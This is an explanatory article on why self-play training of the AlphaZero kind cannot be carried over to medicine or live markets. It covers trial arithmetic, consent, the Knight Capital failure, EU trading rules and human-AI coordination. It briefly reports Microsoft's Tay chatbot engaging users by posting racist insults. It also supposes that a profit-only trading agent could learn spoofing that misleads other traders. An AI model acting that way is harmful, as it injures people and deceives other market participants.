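# Training AI where self-play would be unsafe: medicine, markets and other real-world domains

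## How self-play works and what it requires

Self-play is a method of training an artificial intelligence program by having it compete or practise against itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) traces the idea to the 1950s, when the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that learned in part by playing one side against the other. In the 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, used a similar method to bring a backgammon program to expert level. The best-known example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which in 2017 started with only the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go and went on to beat a champion program in each.

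Hospitals and trading firms would also like programs that make long chains of decisions well, and self-play in games suggests a way to train them without waiting for human examples. But a program cannot practice millions of times on patients or in live markets, and the other parties to a negotiation are not copies of the program. The possible substitutes for self-play in these domains depend on what a game provides.

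### Learning by trial and error

Self-play is a branch of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. The program, usually called the agent, is always in some state, such as a position on a board. When it chooses an action, the state changes and the agent receives a number called a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected total reward.

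*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, defines the total reward from time t as r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86. Many tasks also divide into episodes, such as single games of chess. Each episode has a definite end, after which the agent starts again.

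Nobody shows the agent the right action, so it has to find good actions by exploration, which means trying actions with uncertain results to learn from them. An agent that always takes the action that looks best never discovers that another was better. An agent that gathers its own experience must therefore spend part of its time taking actions that look like mistakes, including many that are.

### One training cycle of AlphaZero

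*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a loop in which a neural network guides a search, the search chooses the moves in each game, and the network is retrained on those games. Given a position, the network outputs a set of probabilities p, one for each possible move, and a single value v, which estimates the outcome of the game from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). The network's parameters start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

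Before each move, the program searches ahead by running 800 simulations from the current position, each following one line of play. It favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to high values so far, and that it has not yet tried often. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program includes that estimate in the averages for the moves that led there. At the end, the program counts how often it tried each move from the current position and turns these counts into probabilities π. These are usually a better guide than p alone, because the program has explored the moves the network rated as probable and spent less time on those that turned out badly.

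The program then picks each move with probability proportional to its visit count, playing both sides with the same network until the game ends. To keep exploring, it does not always take the most visited move, and it adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search. The rules of the game determine the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.

Each position from the finished games becomes a training example, paired with the search probabilities π and the eventual result z. Training changes the network's parameters θ to reduce the quantity

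(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² shrinks as the predicted value approaches the real result, and −π·log p shrinks as the network's move probabilities approach those of the search. The remaining term, c‖θ‖², discourages very large parameters. So the network learns to guess at once what previously took 800 simulations to work out. The improved network then guides the next searches, which start from better guesses. AlphaZero always plays with the latest parameters, whereas its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, switched to a new network only after that network had beaten the previous best by a set margin.

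Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, or roughly 1,360 a second, on 5,000 of Google's specialised processors. Shogi took 24 million games. For Go, the 2017 preprint gives 21 million games in 34 hours, but the final paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, gives 140 million in 13 days, as Yamashita pointed out in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, a message to a computer Go mailing list. The final paper also reports the longest test of the chess program, 1,000 games against the champion engine Stockfish, of which AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

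### The conditions behind the result

Several features of board games make this loop possible. *Where is the world rich in feedback?*, an Educating Silicon blog essay on where AI can find useful training signals, lists most of them.

AlphaZero depends on a simulator, a program that stands in for the real environment and returns the results of actions, that is exact and takes little compute to run. A chess simulator applies the real rules of the game, so a policy that wins in the simulator also wins on a real board. AlphaZero uses the simulator both to play practice games and to search for moves. If a game runs to 40 moves a side, 800 simulations a move make 64,000 simulated lines per game and nearly three trillion over all of the chess training, which is feasible because the simulator takes so little compute. Exactness matters because a search for the highest value will also find any simulator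 error that produces high values, and training will then build that error into the policy.

Self-play also requires that mistakes harm nobody. Educating Silicon does not list this requirement, presumably because it is obvious in a board game. AlphaZero began with random moves and deliberately kept playing doubtful ones until the end of training, but the only losers in those 44 million games were programs.

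A copy of the learner can serve as its opponent, which is then always available and of the right strength. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) explains why strength matters. A learner wins almost every game against a much weaker opponent whatever it does, so a small change in its play hardly alters its results, which then give little information about how to improve. A copy avoids this problem because it improves exactly as fast as the learner does. Ilya Sutskever, then research director of OpenAI, made the same point to Quanta Magazine, saying that the opponent immediately turns the learner's discoveries against it.

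The score is clear in games like chess, where nobody has to judge whether a position is checkmate, and a program cannot satisfy the rules for a win in a way that a chess player would not accept. Most Go games between equal players end with a winner, so nearly every game gives information about which way of playing is better.

Episodes in games like chess and Go are short. According to Educating Silicon, a chess game lasts about 40 moves and a game of Go about 200, so the program gets its score soon after the decisions that produced it and can play many games in a day. Longer episodes weaken the learning signal. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than a hundredth of its value, and without discounting the program still has to work out which of the 500 actions led to the reward.

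Some of these conditions are stricter than others. Games of StarCraft II, a video game, often run to thousands of moves, yet DeepMind's program *AlphaStar* reached the Grandmaster rank, though it needed records of human games to get started. More computing power can largely overcome the difficulty of long games, but it cannot make up for a trial that injures someone.

### Why two-player zero-sum games are special

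In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, there is a proof that a program can prepare for other opponents by practicing against a copy of itself. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing strategy alone.

Suppose two players, Ann and Bob, are at an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, and Ann's average result is V. If Bob switches to another strategy, he cannot gain, by the definition of equilibrium. Since his gains are Ann's losses, her average cannot fall below V. In a balanced game, where neither side starts with an advantage, V is zero, so an equilibrium player does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes the success of self-play without human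 data in chess, Go and poker to this guarantee. It means the program needs no information about its future opponents.

*Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) describes another convenient property of equilibria in these two-player zero-sum games. If a game has several equilibria, one player can take a strategy from one and the opponent a strategy from another, and the pair is still an equilibrium. Two programs trained separately therefore don't have to agree on which equilibrium to play. Driving, which is not zero-sum, lacks this property. Everyone keeping left is an equilibrium and so is everyone keeping right, but a driver who keeps left where others keep right does badly. Where players need to cooperate, as in the board game Diplomacy, the guarantee no longer holds, even with unlimited computing power.

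The guarantee is also modest, because equilibrium play protects the player but is not designed to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) notes that this gives an equal chance of a win, a loss or a draw against any opponent. The odds are the same even against someone who always plays rock, whom a more observant player would beat every time.

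Self-play also doesn't always find the equilibrium. Suppose a program starts by always playing rock and is trained to beat its latest version. The second version always plays paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each version beats its predecessor in every game, so a chart of wins against the previous version would show perfect progress even though the program has learned nothing. Balduzzi and colleagues trace this failure to simple self-play's assumption that a version that beats the last one also beats all the earlier ones. The assumption holds in games where each player has a single level of skill and the higher level wins. Chess and Go come close enough to this for AlphaZero's training to work. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) shows that always responding to the opponent's last policy can fail to converge even in games where the players see everything.

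The usual fix is to train against a mixture of versions instead of only the latest. In fictitious play, the oldest such method, each player plays the best response to the average of the opponent's past play, and in two-player zero-sum games those averages approach an equilibrium. Other methods keep a population of past policies and choose opponents from it. Balduzzi and colleagues tried this on Colonel Blotto and a related game. In Colonel Blotto, players divide limited forces between battlefields, and strategies readily beat one another in circles. Training against a population greatly outperformed plain self-play in both games.

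Hidden information causes a further difficulty. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double whenever either player chooses scissors. The best policy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who plays this way, all three moves are worth exactly zero on average, so a search for the most valuable move, like AlphaZero's, cannot find the 40-40-20 split. Hidden cards or pieces, at least, are no longer a reason to expect self-play to fail. The paper's program, ReBeL, treats the players' beliefs about the hidden facts as part of the state. It provably converges to an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game, and it beat a top professional at two-player poker. More recently, Ataraxos, which also combines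 self-play with search, has reached what *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls "vastly superhuman performance" in Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identity of the enemy's pieces.

### What self-play is not

Reinforcement learning does not need an opponent. In 2013 DeepMind trained a program on seven Atari video games, and it reached expert level at three of them. It learned by trial and error in a fixed environment, without playing against a copy of itself. Much of the work on medical treatment is similar, since a disease is not an opponent that learns from the doctor's choices. Like self-play, this kind of learning requires a simulator, harmless mistakes and a score, but the zero-sum guarantee does not apply to it.

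People also use "self-play" more loosely, for a language model that writes practice problems and then tries to solve them. This can work in mathematics and programming because something outside the model checks the answers, such as a compiler or the proof checker Lean. But the model need not have an opponent whose gain is its loss, so there may be no equilibrium to approach. The feedback is also less informative. Educating Silicon points out that a checker only accepts or rejects an answer, and a rejection doesn't show what to change, whereas a decisive game between two players at least shows which of them played better. If the checker is unreliable, nothing else in the setup corrects its mistakes.

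### No safe place to practise, and no reliable score

Researchers had doubts about taking self-play beyond games almost as soon as AlphaZero appeared. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student at Berkeley working on robot arms, told Quanta Magazine that all the results had come "in settings where you can perfectly simulate the world". A robot arm could learn basic physics in simulation, Finn said, but simulation missed the details of touching surfaces, so the arm would also need real experience to screw on a bottle cap or carry out an intricate operation. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the University of Montreal, wrote of a huge difference between "a true perfect model of the environment" and an estimated one learned by a program, especially when reality is complex.

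The article described StarCraft II as a game that AI still could not beat, but AlphaStar succeeded at it soon afterwards. That result has little bearing on Finn's objection, because StarCraft II is itself a program and its simulator is exact. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor at DeepMind, tested Bengio's objection more directly. It searches with a learned model of the game and plays chess, shogi and Go extremely well, so the search does not strictly need an exact model. But MuZero's practice games still ran under the real rules, so whenever its learned model was wrong, the next game could reveal the error harmlessly. A learned model of a patient can't be corrected this way without risking harm to patients.

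Finn and Bengio were discussing where an AI can practise, but the same article also raises the difficulty of defining its goal. A self-driving car has to deliver its passenger promptly, obey the law and give proper weight to human life, and nobody has a formula that combines these into a single score. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, gave the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to engage people. Tay had the wrong goal and was practising in public. It engaged people by posting racist insults, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

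Outside games, mistakes in training can do harm, and results can be hard to score. These are separate problems, though they are easy to confuse because games have neither. A program that writes essays can produce a million bad drafts without hurting anybody, but it has no score that reliably ranks them. A program that trades in a live market can measure its profit exactly, but its experiments cost real money. A good simulator would help the trading program but not the essay-writing program, which needs a better judge. Medicine often has both problems, because a wrong dose harms the patient who receives it and the outcome that matters may take years to appear.

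## Why trial and error is ruled out on patients and in live markets

AlphaZero could learn from 44 million games of chess because nobody suffered when it played badly. The argument against running the same loop on patients or in a live market has three premises:

1. A program that learns by exploration takes many bad actions along the way.
2. In a hospital or a market, each bad action falls on people whom nobody can put back where they were.
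3. What the program learns does not make up for the harm.

If these claims are true, nobody may run the trial-and-error loop. Each needs some qualification, and the claim that learning never makes up for harm is wrong as stated, since a good clinical trial can save far more lives than are lost in it. The conclusion still holds, mostly because self-play needs so many attempts and because there are rules about who may bear a risk for whose benefit.

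### Bad actions during training

AlphaZero began by playing random moves. A medical program that began by choosing drugs and doses at random would kill patients, and most of the deaths would not add to medical knowledge because any nurse could have predicted them.

An agent can skip this stage if it starts from human practice. *Advanced Topics in Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Hanna from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes a program that first learns to imitate logged decisions, which takes it straight to an acceptable policy, and only then learns from its own. Hanna notes that this may bias the program against novel behaviour. Imitation greatly reduces the number of bad actions but cannot remove them. Testing whether an unusual dose works better than the customary one still means giving it to patients, and there is good reason to avoid many unusual doses.

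A large penalty for harm would not protect the first patients, because in trial and error the agent learns of a penalty by incurring it. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a review of the field, Zhao (2026) warns that optimization can accept a penalty in exchange for enough reward elsewhere, and therefore advises against expressing absolute clinical prohibitions only as large negative rewards. Hanna's slides mention a "watchdog" controller that takes over when the agent does something unsafe. This controller works for dangers that doctors already know about and can write down, but not for those that only exploration would reveal.

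### Patients cannot start again

A chess program can return to the same position as often as it needs to, but a doctor cannot return a patient to an earlier state. A patient who is given too much of a drug cannot have the dose undone, and may die. This matters morally, and it also makes learning slower. To compare two treatments, a doctor has to give them to different people, whose differences in age, illness and luck make the effect of the treatment harder to detect.

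Some medical actions carry less risk. For example, some health programs send advice by phone, such as a suggestion to take a walk, and a badly timed suggestion is only a nuisance. Zhao accepts that such a program can vary its messages randomly and often, which would be unethical for a high-risk treatment. Scheduling decisions also look harmless, but an appointment for one patient can delay another's. Each decision may carry little risk, but a program that repeatedly passes over the same people can seriously harm them.

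### The arithmetic of a single comparison

Suppose that 30% of patients in intensive care die under the usual treatment, and that a new treatment lowers this to 28%. That would be a valuable discovery, because it would save one patient in every 50. Researchers often plan a trial to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. They also accept a 5% chance of finding a difference between two treatments that are in fact equally good. The number of patients they need in each arm, or treatment group, is then approximately

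n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The terms p(1 − p) measure how much outcomes vary by chance from patient to patient, and here they add up to 0.21 + 0.2016 = 0.4116. The squared difference between the death rates is 0.02², or 0.0004. So n is 7.84 × 0.4116 / 0.0004, which comes to about 8,070 patients per arm and 16,100 in all, for one comparison between two treatments. Because the formula squares the difference, an improvement half as large would need about four times as many patients.

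AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training, at a rate of 16,100 roughly every 12 seconds. *Evaluating the clinical and cost-effectiveness of a conservative approach to oxygen therapy*, the protocol for a British trial called UK-ROX, reports that around 184,000 adults enter intensive care in the United Kingdom each year and that over 30% of them, or at least 55,000, receive mechanical ventilation. If every ventilated patient took part in research, the country could make three or four comparisons of 16,100 patients a year, and it would take about 800 years to reach 44 million patients.

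The comparison with chess is inexact. A learning program can change its behaviour on weaker evidence than a trial requires, and it can learn from many decisions during one patient's stay. But the calculation covers only two treatments, while a full policy must choose among many doses, at many moments, for many kinds of patient. These extra choices probably increase the evidence needed by more than the first two factors reduce it.

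Smaller trials are cheaper but easily mislead. With 240 patients in each arm, chance alone would typically move the measured difference by about four percentage points, twice the real effect. The worse treatment would come out ahead in almost a third of such trials. The article *Heterogeneity of treatment effect* describes a trial of oxygen therapy in 480 critically ill patients, in which 11.6% died when doctors limited the oxygen and 20.2% died under conventional care. Other researchers did not find similar results, and critics faulted the trial's design. A program that accepted the trial's results without question would have changed its policy sharply.

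Trial and error on patients would also be slow. The main outcome in UK-ROX is death within 90 days, so a program that waits for the results of one version of its policy before making the next can make only about four revisions a year. AlphaZero completed its entire chess training in nine hours. Adding hospitals would provide more data for each revision but would not shorten the wait. The program could use a quicker measure, such as the length of a hospital stay, but Zhao warns that this can reward sending patients home too early.

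### Consent, uncertainty and the benefit to others

Doctors do experiment on patients, and the usual conditions are informed consent and equipoise. Informed consent means that people learn what an experiment involves, including its risks and the alternatives, and are free to refuse. Equipoise means that the profession as a whole is genuinely uncertain which treatment is better, even if an individual doctor has a hunch, so nobody in either arm of a trial is knowingly given inferior care.

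Free exploration fits badly with both informed consent and equipoise. A patient can agree to receive one of two treatments that a doctor has described, but a learning agent's policy changes during training, so nobody can tell the patient in advance what it will do. Equipoise excludes even more, because every doctor knows that most of what an untrained agent might try is worse than usual care. The problem continues after the agent becomes competent if it keeps exploring throughout training, as AlphaZero did.

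Equipoise also weakens as evidence comes in. *Heterogeneity of treatment effect* gives the example of HYPERS2S, a trial in which some patients with septic shock breathed pure oxygen for 24 hours. The researchers stopped it early for safety, after recruiting 442 patients, because more people were dying in the pure-oxygen group, although the excess was not statistically significant. More data at that point might have helped a learning program, but the researchers could not justify collecting it.

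Consent is the more flexible of the two conditions. Patients on a ventilator can rarely discuss a research protocol, so an ethics committee allowed the UK-ROX researchers to begin treatment and ask for permission afterwards, which is called deferred consent. This is easier to accept for a choice between two ordinary oxygen levels, when doctors are unsure which is better, than it would be for an action that a program had picked at random.

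Measured in lives, the knowledge gained from a trial can outweigh the harm to patients. Suppose the new treatment in the example is worse than usual care, with 30% of patients dying instead of 28%. The trial then causes about 160 extra deaths. If the new treatment is instead better by the same margin, and all ventilated patients in the United Kingdom go on to receive it, it saves about 1,100 lives a year. Someone who simply added up lives would approve of the trial, and might approve of much riskier ones.

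The World Medical Association (1964), in its Declaration of Helsinki as revised in 2024, accepts that the main purpose of medical research is to generate knowledge, but adds that this purpose "can never take precedence over the rights and interests of individual research participants." A benefit to future patients should therefore not justify harm to present ones. Someone who cares only about the total benefit to present and future patients can reject this, but would still have to show that there is no less harmful way to get the knowledge than random dosing, which is about the most wasteful method there is.

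### What an exploratory order does to a market

The ethical case against trial and error is weaker in finance, because a trading firm mostly risks its own money, which it is entitled to do. But experiments in a market are expensive and disturb the market behavior they are meant to measure.

*Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) subtracts costs from a portfolio's return, including fees, the spread, price impact and delay. The spread is the gap between the highest price that buyers offer and the lowest that sellers accept. If buyers offer $99.99 for a share and sellers ask $100.01, an agent that buys 100 shares and immediately sells them loses $2 plus fees, even if the market does not move. An agent that ran 44 million such experiments, one for each of AlphaZero's chess games, would lose $88 million before fees.

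A large order can move the price, an effect called market impact. A large buy order, for example, uses up the cheapest offers, and other traders may raise their prices in response. The agent then sees the price after its order but not what the price would have been without it, and it cannot replay the same minute to find out. The agent can avoid most of this effect by placing very small orders, but then it learns little about trading in large amounts.

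Other traders can also profit from what an agent's experiments reveal. If the agent keeps buying in small pieces, they may work out that a larger purchase is coming and buy first. In self-play, by contrast, the opponent learns only from games in which nobody loses money. Experiments in a live market can also lose money for people who have nothing to do with them but happen to buy or sell while the price is distorted.

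### Knight Capital, August 2012

The failure of Knight Capital shows how large those effects can become. Knight was an American broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs sent senseless orders into a live market at great speed, as an unrestrained, untrained agent would, although the program was not learning or exploring. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

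Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them out to be executed. In late July 2012 it began installing new code on the eight servers that ran SMARS, but a technician missed one. That server still held an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on. Power Peg was originally able to stop when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that tracked how much of an order had been filled, without retesting Power Peg.

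On August 1 the eighth server received 212 customer orders and kept filling them without stopping. In about 45 minutes Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second, which is slightly faster than AlphaZero played its practice games. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of other shares, which it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

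Knight's trading also affected the prices other investors got, making some worse and others better. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%.

Knight's staff had a chance to prevent all this, because an internal system sent them 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but they did not generally read such messages. They later tried to fix the fault while the system was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began to make the same mistake. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013), the first in which the regulator enforced its rule on controls for brokers with direct access to the market.

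Not every experiment in a live market ends this way. The account in which the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. With working limits, the same fault would have cost far less. But those limits would also have stopped it after a small number of bad trades, and self-play depends on making bad moves in very large numbers.

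### Rules on testing and on probing orders

Knight had a smaller accident earlier, in October 2011. After a weekend disaster-recovery test, one of its trading desks kept using the test data on Monday to generate real price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires an investment firm to make sure that a trading algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and to test for this in an environment separate from the one in which it trades. Before deployment, the firm must also set limits on the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades, on the price, value and number of its orders, on its positions, and on the number of trading venues it uses. The firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately. If a strategy runs repeatedly, the system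 must switch itself off after a set number of executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

None of this forbids an algorithm from learning from live trading. But the algorithm has to behave acceptably before it starts, which rules out anything like AlphaZero's early phase of random play. Constant learning is also difficult, because someone designated by senior management must authorise every substantial update. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, counts any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour as a material change or substantial update. ESMA lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes after which firms should consider testing again, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change. A firm that followed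 this guidance strictly while updating a trading agent as often as AlphaZero was updated would have to test it almost constantly.

The law also limits which orders an agent may try. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014) defines market manipulation to include orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. It explicitly covers algorithmic trading, and its examples include orders that start or worsen a trend or make it harder for others to identify genuine orders. Traders are exempt if they can show legitimate reasons and an accepted market practice. Since the wording refers to an order's likely effect, an agent that placed and cancelled orders at random could break the rule without anyone meaning to deceive. The American ban on spoofing is narrower, since the U.S. Code (2024) defines spoofing as bidding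 or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. It is not obvious whose intent would count if a program found the tactic by itself. An agent might well do so, because training that rewards only profit gives it no reason to avoid misleading other traders when that is profitable.

Even a small, harmless-looking order can attract suspicion. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2016) lists "ping orders" among the practices that may indicate manipulation. These are small orders sent to find out what hidden orders others have placed, particularly on "dark" platforms, which do not display them. The list also includes "phishing", which means trading to uncover other people's orders and then exploiting the information. An indicator is not proof of an offence, but placing an order to get information is a fair description of exploration. A revision that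 the Commission sent to the Council of the EU in April 2026, *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2026), leaves the entry on ping orders unchanged. It adds that authorities may assess the indicators over periods longer or shorter than a trading day, which the Commission considers particularly relevant to algorithmic trading.

### Clinical trials and test orders as a ration

Some trial and error does happen in medicine and markets. Doctors run trials all the time, and traders send small orders to see how the market responds. But society allows far less experimentation in these domains than self-play uses.

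UK-ROX was a large trial by medical standards. It began in May 2021 and planned to recruit 16,500 patients in about 100 intensive care units. It compared usual oxygen therapy with the lowest oxygen concentration that would keep a patient's blood oxygen saturation at around 90%. Skrifvars and Aneman (2025) discussed the result in *Restrictive Oxygen Use Did Not Improve Outcomes in the UK ROX Study*. The result was useful to doctors, who had been unsure how much oxygen to give, but the trial answered only one question about two options. AlphaZero's chess training used about 2,700 times as many games as UK-ROX planned to recruit patients.

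Traders can place far more test orders than doctors can run trials, and they learn the results in seconds. How many they can place depends on how much money they are willing to lose, the limits they set before deployment, and the laws against market manipulation. Outsiders can't easily tell how much anyone learns this way, since Zhu and Cai found few audited records of AI systems trading with real money.

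How far a ration of real-world trials goes depends on what the agent still has to learn. Choosing between two finished policies may take a single trial, whereas an agent that has to discover a policy from random actions would use up the whole ration before it became competent. This is why Zhao recommends starting with old records and simulation, then moving to silent deployment, in which a program runs on live cases but nobody acts on its output. The program should influence care only after that, first as limited decision support for doctors and then in controlled studies, as far as the risk permits.

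## Opponents and stakeholders who are not copies of the learner

Starting in simulation, as Zhao advises, protects patients and markets from a learner's early mistakes. But a simulator can get every rule right and still train a policy that fails in use, because the result may depend on other people. For example, the rules of a wage negotiation determine which offers are legal, not which ones a union will accept. Self-play uses copies of the learner as the other players. This is harmless in chess, where an equilibrium policy holds up against any opponent. When players need one another's cooperation, however, using copies amounts to assuming that people will behave like the learner, which is often wrong.

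### A game with two right answers

Suppose two allied generals must each attack in the north or the south and cannot talk beforehand. The attack succeeds only if they choose the same place. Each cell lists the agent's reward first, then its partner's.

| | Partner goes north | Partner goes south |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes north | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent goes south | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two generals each score 1 if they go the same way and 0 if they don't. Both going north is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both going south, because a general who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Suppose an agent trains against a copy of itself, and its random starting parameters make it go south 51% of the time. South then earns 0.51 on average and north 0.49, so training makes the agent slightly more likely to go south. The copy changes too, which makes south even better, and soon both go south every time and get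 a perfect score. The same agent would score zero with human generals who always go north by custom.

More computing power would not help, because the agent has already found a best possible policy for playing with its copy, and the rules give no reason to prefer north. Real tasks contain many such choices. With ten independent choices, each between two equally good options, self-play would match the human custom on all ten in about one run in a thousand.

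This problem is harder to see in competitive games, where an opponent's mistakes help the agent. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives a zero-sum example in which the agent prepares for its opponent's best reply, which guarantees it 3 points, and gets 7 if a human opponent blunders. In the paper's cooperative example, the agent heads for a shared prize of 8, but the human makes a mistake and they get 1, the worst result in the game.

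### Cooking with a stranger

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it, which earns them both 20 points. The researchers designed five kitchens and recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each. They split the records in half and trained an imitation model on each half by behavioural cloning, which means learning to predict the action a person took in each situation. One model served as a practice partner during training, and the other, which no agent had practised with, stood in for a human in the tests.

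The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the stand-in human, where they struggled to match even a plain imitation model. An agent trained with the first imitation model did much better. The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the imitation model beat the self-play methods in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because real people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits.

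The self-play agent's habits worked badly with human partners, though they were not foolish in themselves. In a kitchen with two pots, the agent used only the top one and stood waiting there while its partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it usually went round in only one direction and kept bumping into people until they gave way.

Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that practice with sufficiently varied partners would have worked as well without human data, but conceded that an agent trained in many different kitchens might recover most of the loss. Later researchers tried several kinds of variety. A method called fictitious co-play trains an agent with many self-play partners, saved at different stages of their training so that some are clumsy. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) identifies a flaw in this approach. If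 onion soup earns points fastest, all the skilled partners make onion soup, and the agent then spoils the plans of a person who would rather cook with tomatoes. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) instead produces practice partners with a generative model, which can learn from either simulated or human players. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both the partners and the kitchens. It reports better coordination than earlier methods in tests that included games with 73 people.

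Human records may not be essential in Overcooked, where a program can generate most of the ways two cooks might share a kitchen. They are much harder to do without when agents have to use language. Bakhtin and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper on Diplomacy that agents inventing their own way of communicating would almost certainly not arrive at English.

### Diplomacy without human data

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. A unit can support another player's attack only if the support order exactly matches the attacker's move, so allies with different habits waste their turns. In the "no-press" version, the players cannot talk. If nobody wins outright, the players split the points in proportion to the square of the number of centres each holds, and an average player gets one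 seventh, or 14.3%.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. They trained it on both the seven-player game and a two-player version with the same map and rules, which makes the work close to a controlled experiment. In the two-player game, DORA scored 78% against top human players over 26 games, after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, DORA and SearchBot, a program built from human games, each did badly against six copies of the other. DORA scored 11.0%, which is below average, and SearchBot scored 1.1%.

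The researchers trained DORA a second time, changing only the random seed. When one version played with six copies of the other, it scored 7.5% or 3.2%, depending on which version was the outsider. Although both versions had learned the same game by the same method, they could not work together, like agents that had settled on north and south.

Human data made a large difference. Another program in the paper began with networks trained on human games and kept using a human-trained network to suggest moves during practice. It scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, more than three times DORA's score. But starting from human play is not enough, because the 2022 paper found that ordinary self-play then drifts away from it.

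### A penalty for departing from human play

The remedy is to keep pulling the agent back. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, first train an imitation model on records of human games. This model, τ, gives the probability that a person would take each action. The agent then chooses its policy π to maximise

expected value of π − λ · D(π‖τ)

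D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all actions a of π(a) · log[π(a)/τ(a)]. It is zero when the agent acts exactly as the human model would, and it grows as the agent favours actions that people rarely take. The designer sets λ, which determines how much this costs. If Q(a) is the value of action a, the best policy is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

The agent starts with the probability that a human would take each action, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the action's value, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

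In the two generals example, people might go north 90% of the time while two copies of the agent have drifted into always going south. South is then worth 1 to each copy and north is worth 0. With λ at 1, south gets a weight of 0.1 × e, or 0.27, and north gets 0.9. Both copies therefore switch to going north 77% of the time, which makes north the more valuable choice, and after a few more rounds they go north about 96% of the time. With λ at 0.1, south gets a weight of 0.1 × e¹⁰, or about 2,200, against 0.9 for north, so both copies keep going south. When the agents later play with people, the one trained with λ at 1 makes the same choice as its partner 87% of the time, and the one trained with λ at 0.1 does so only 10% of the time.

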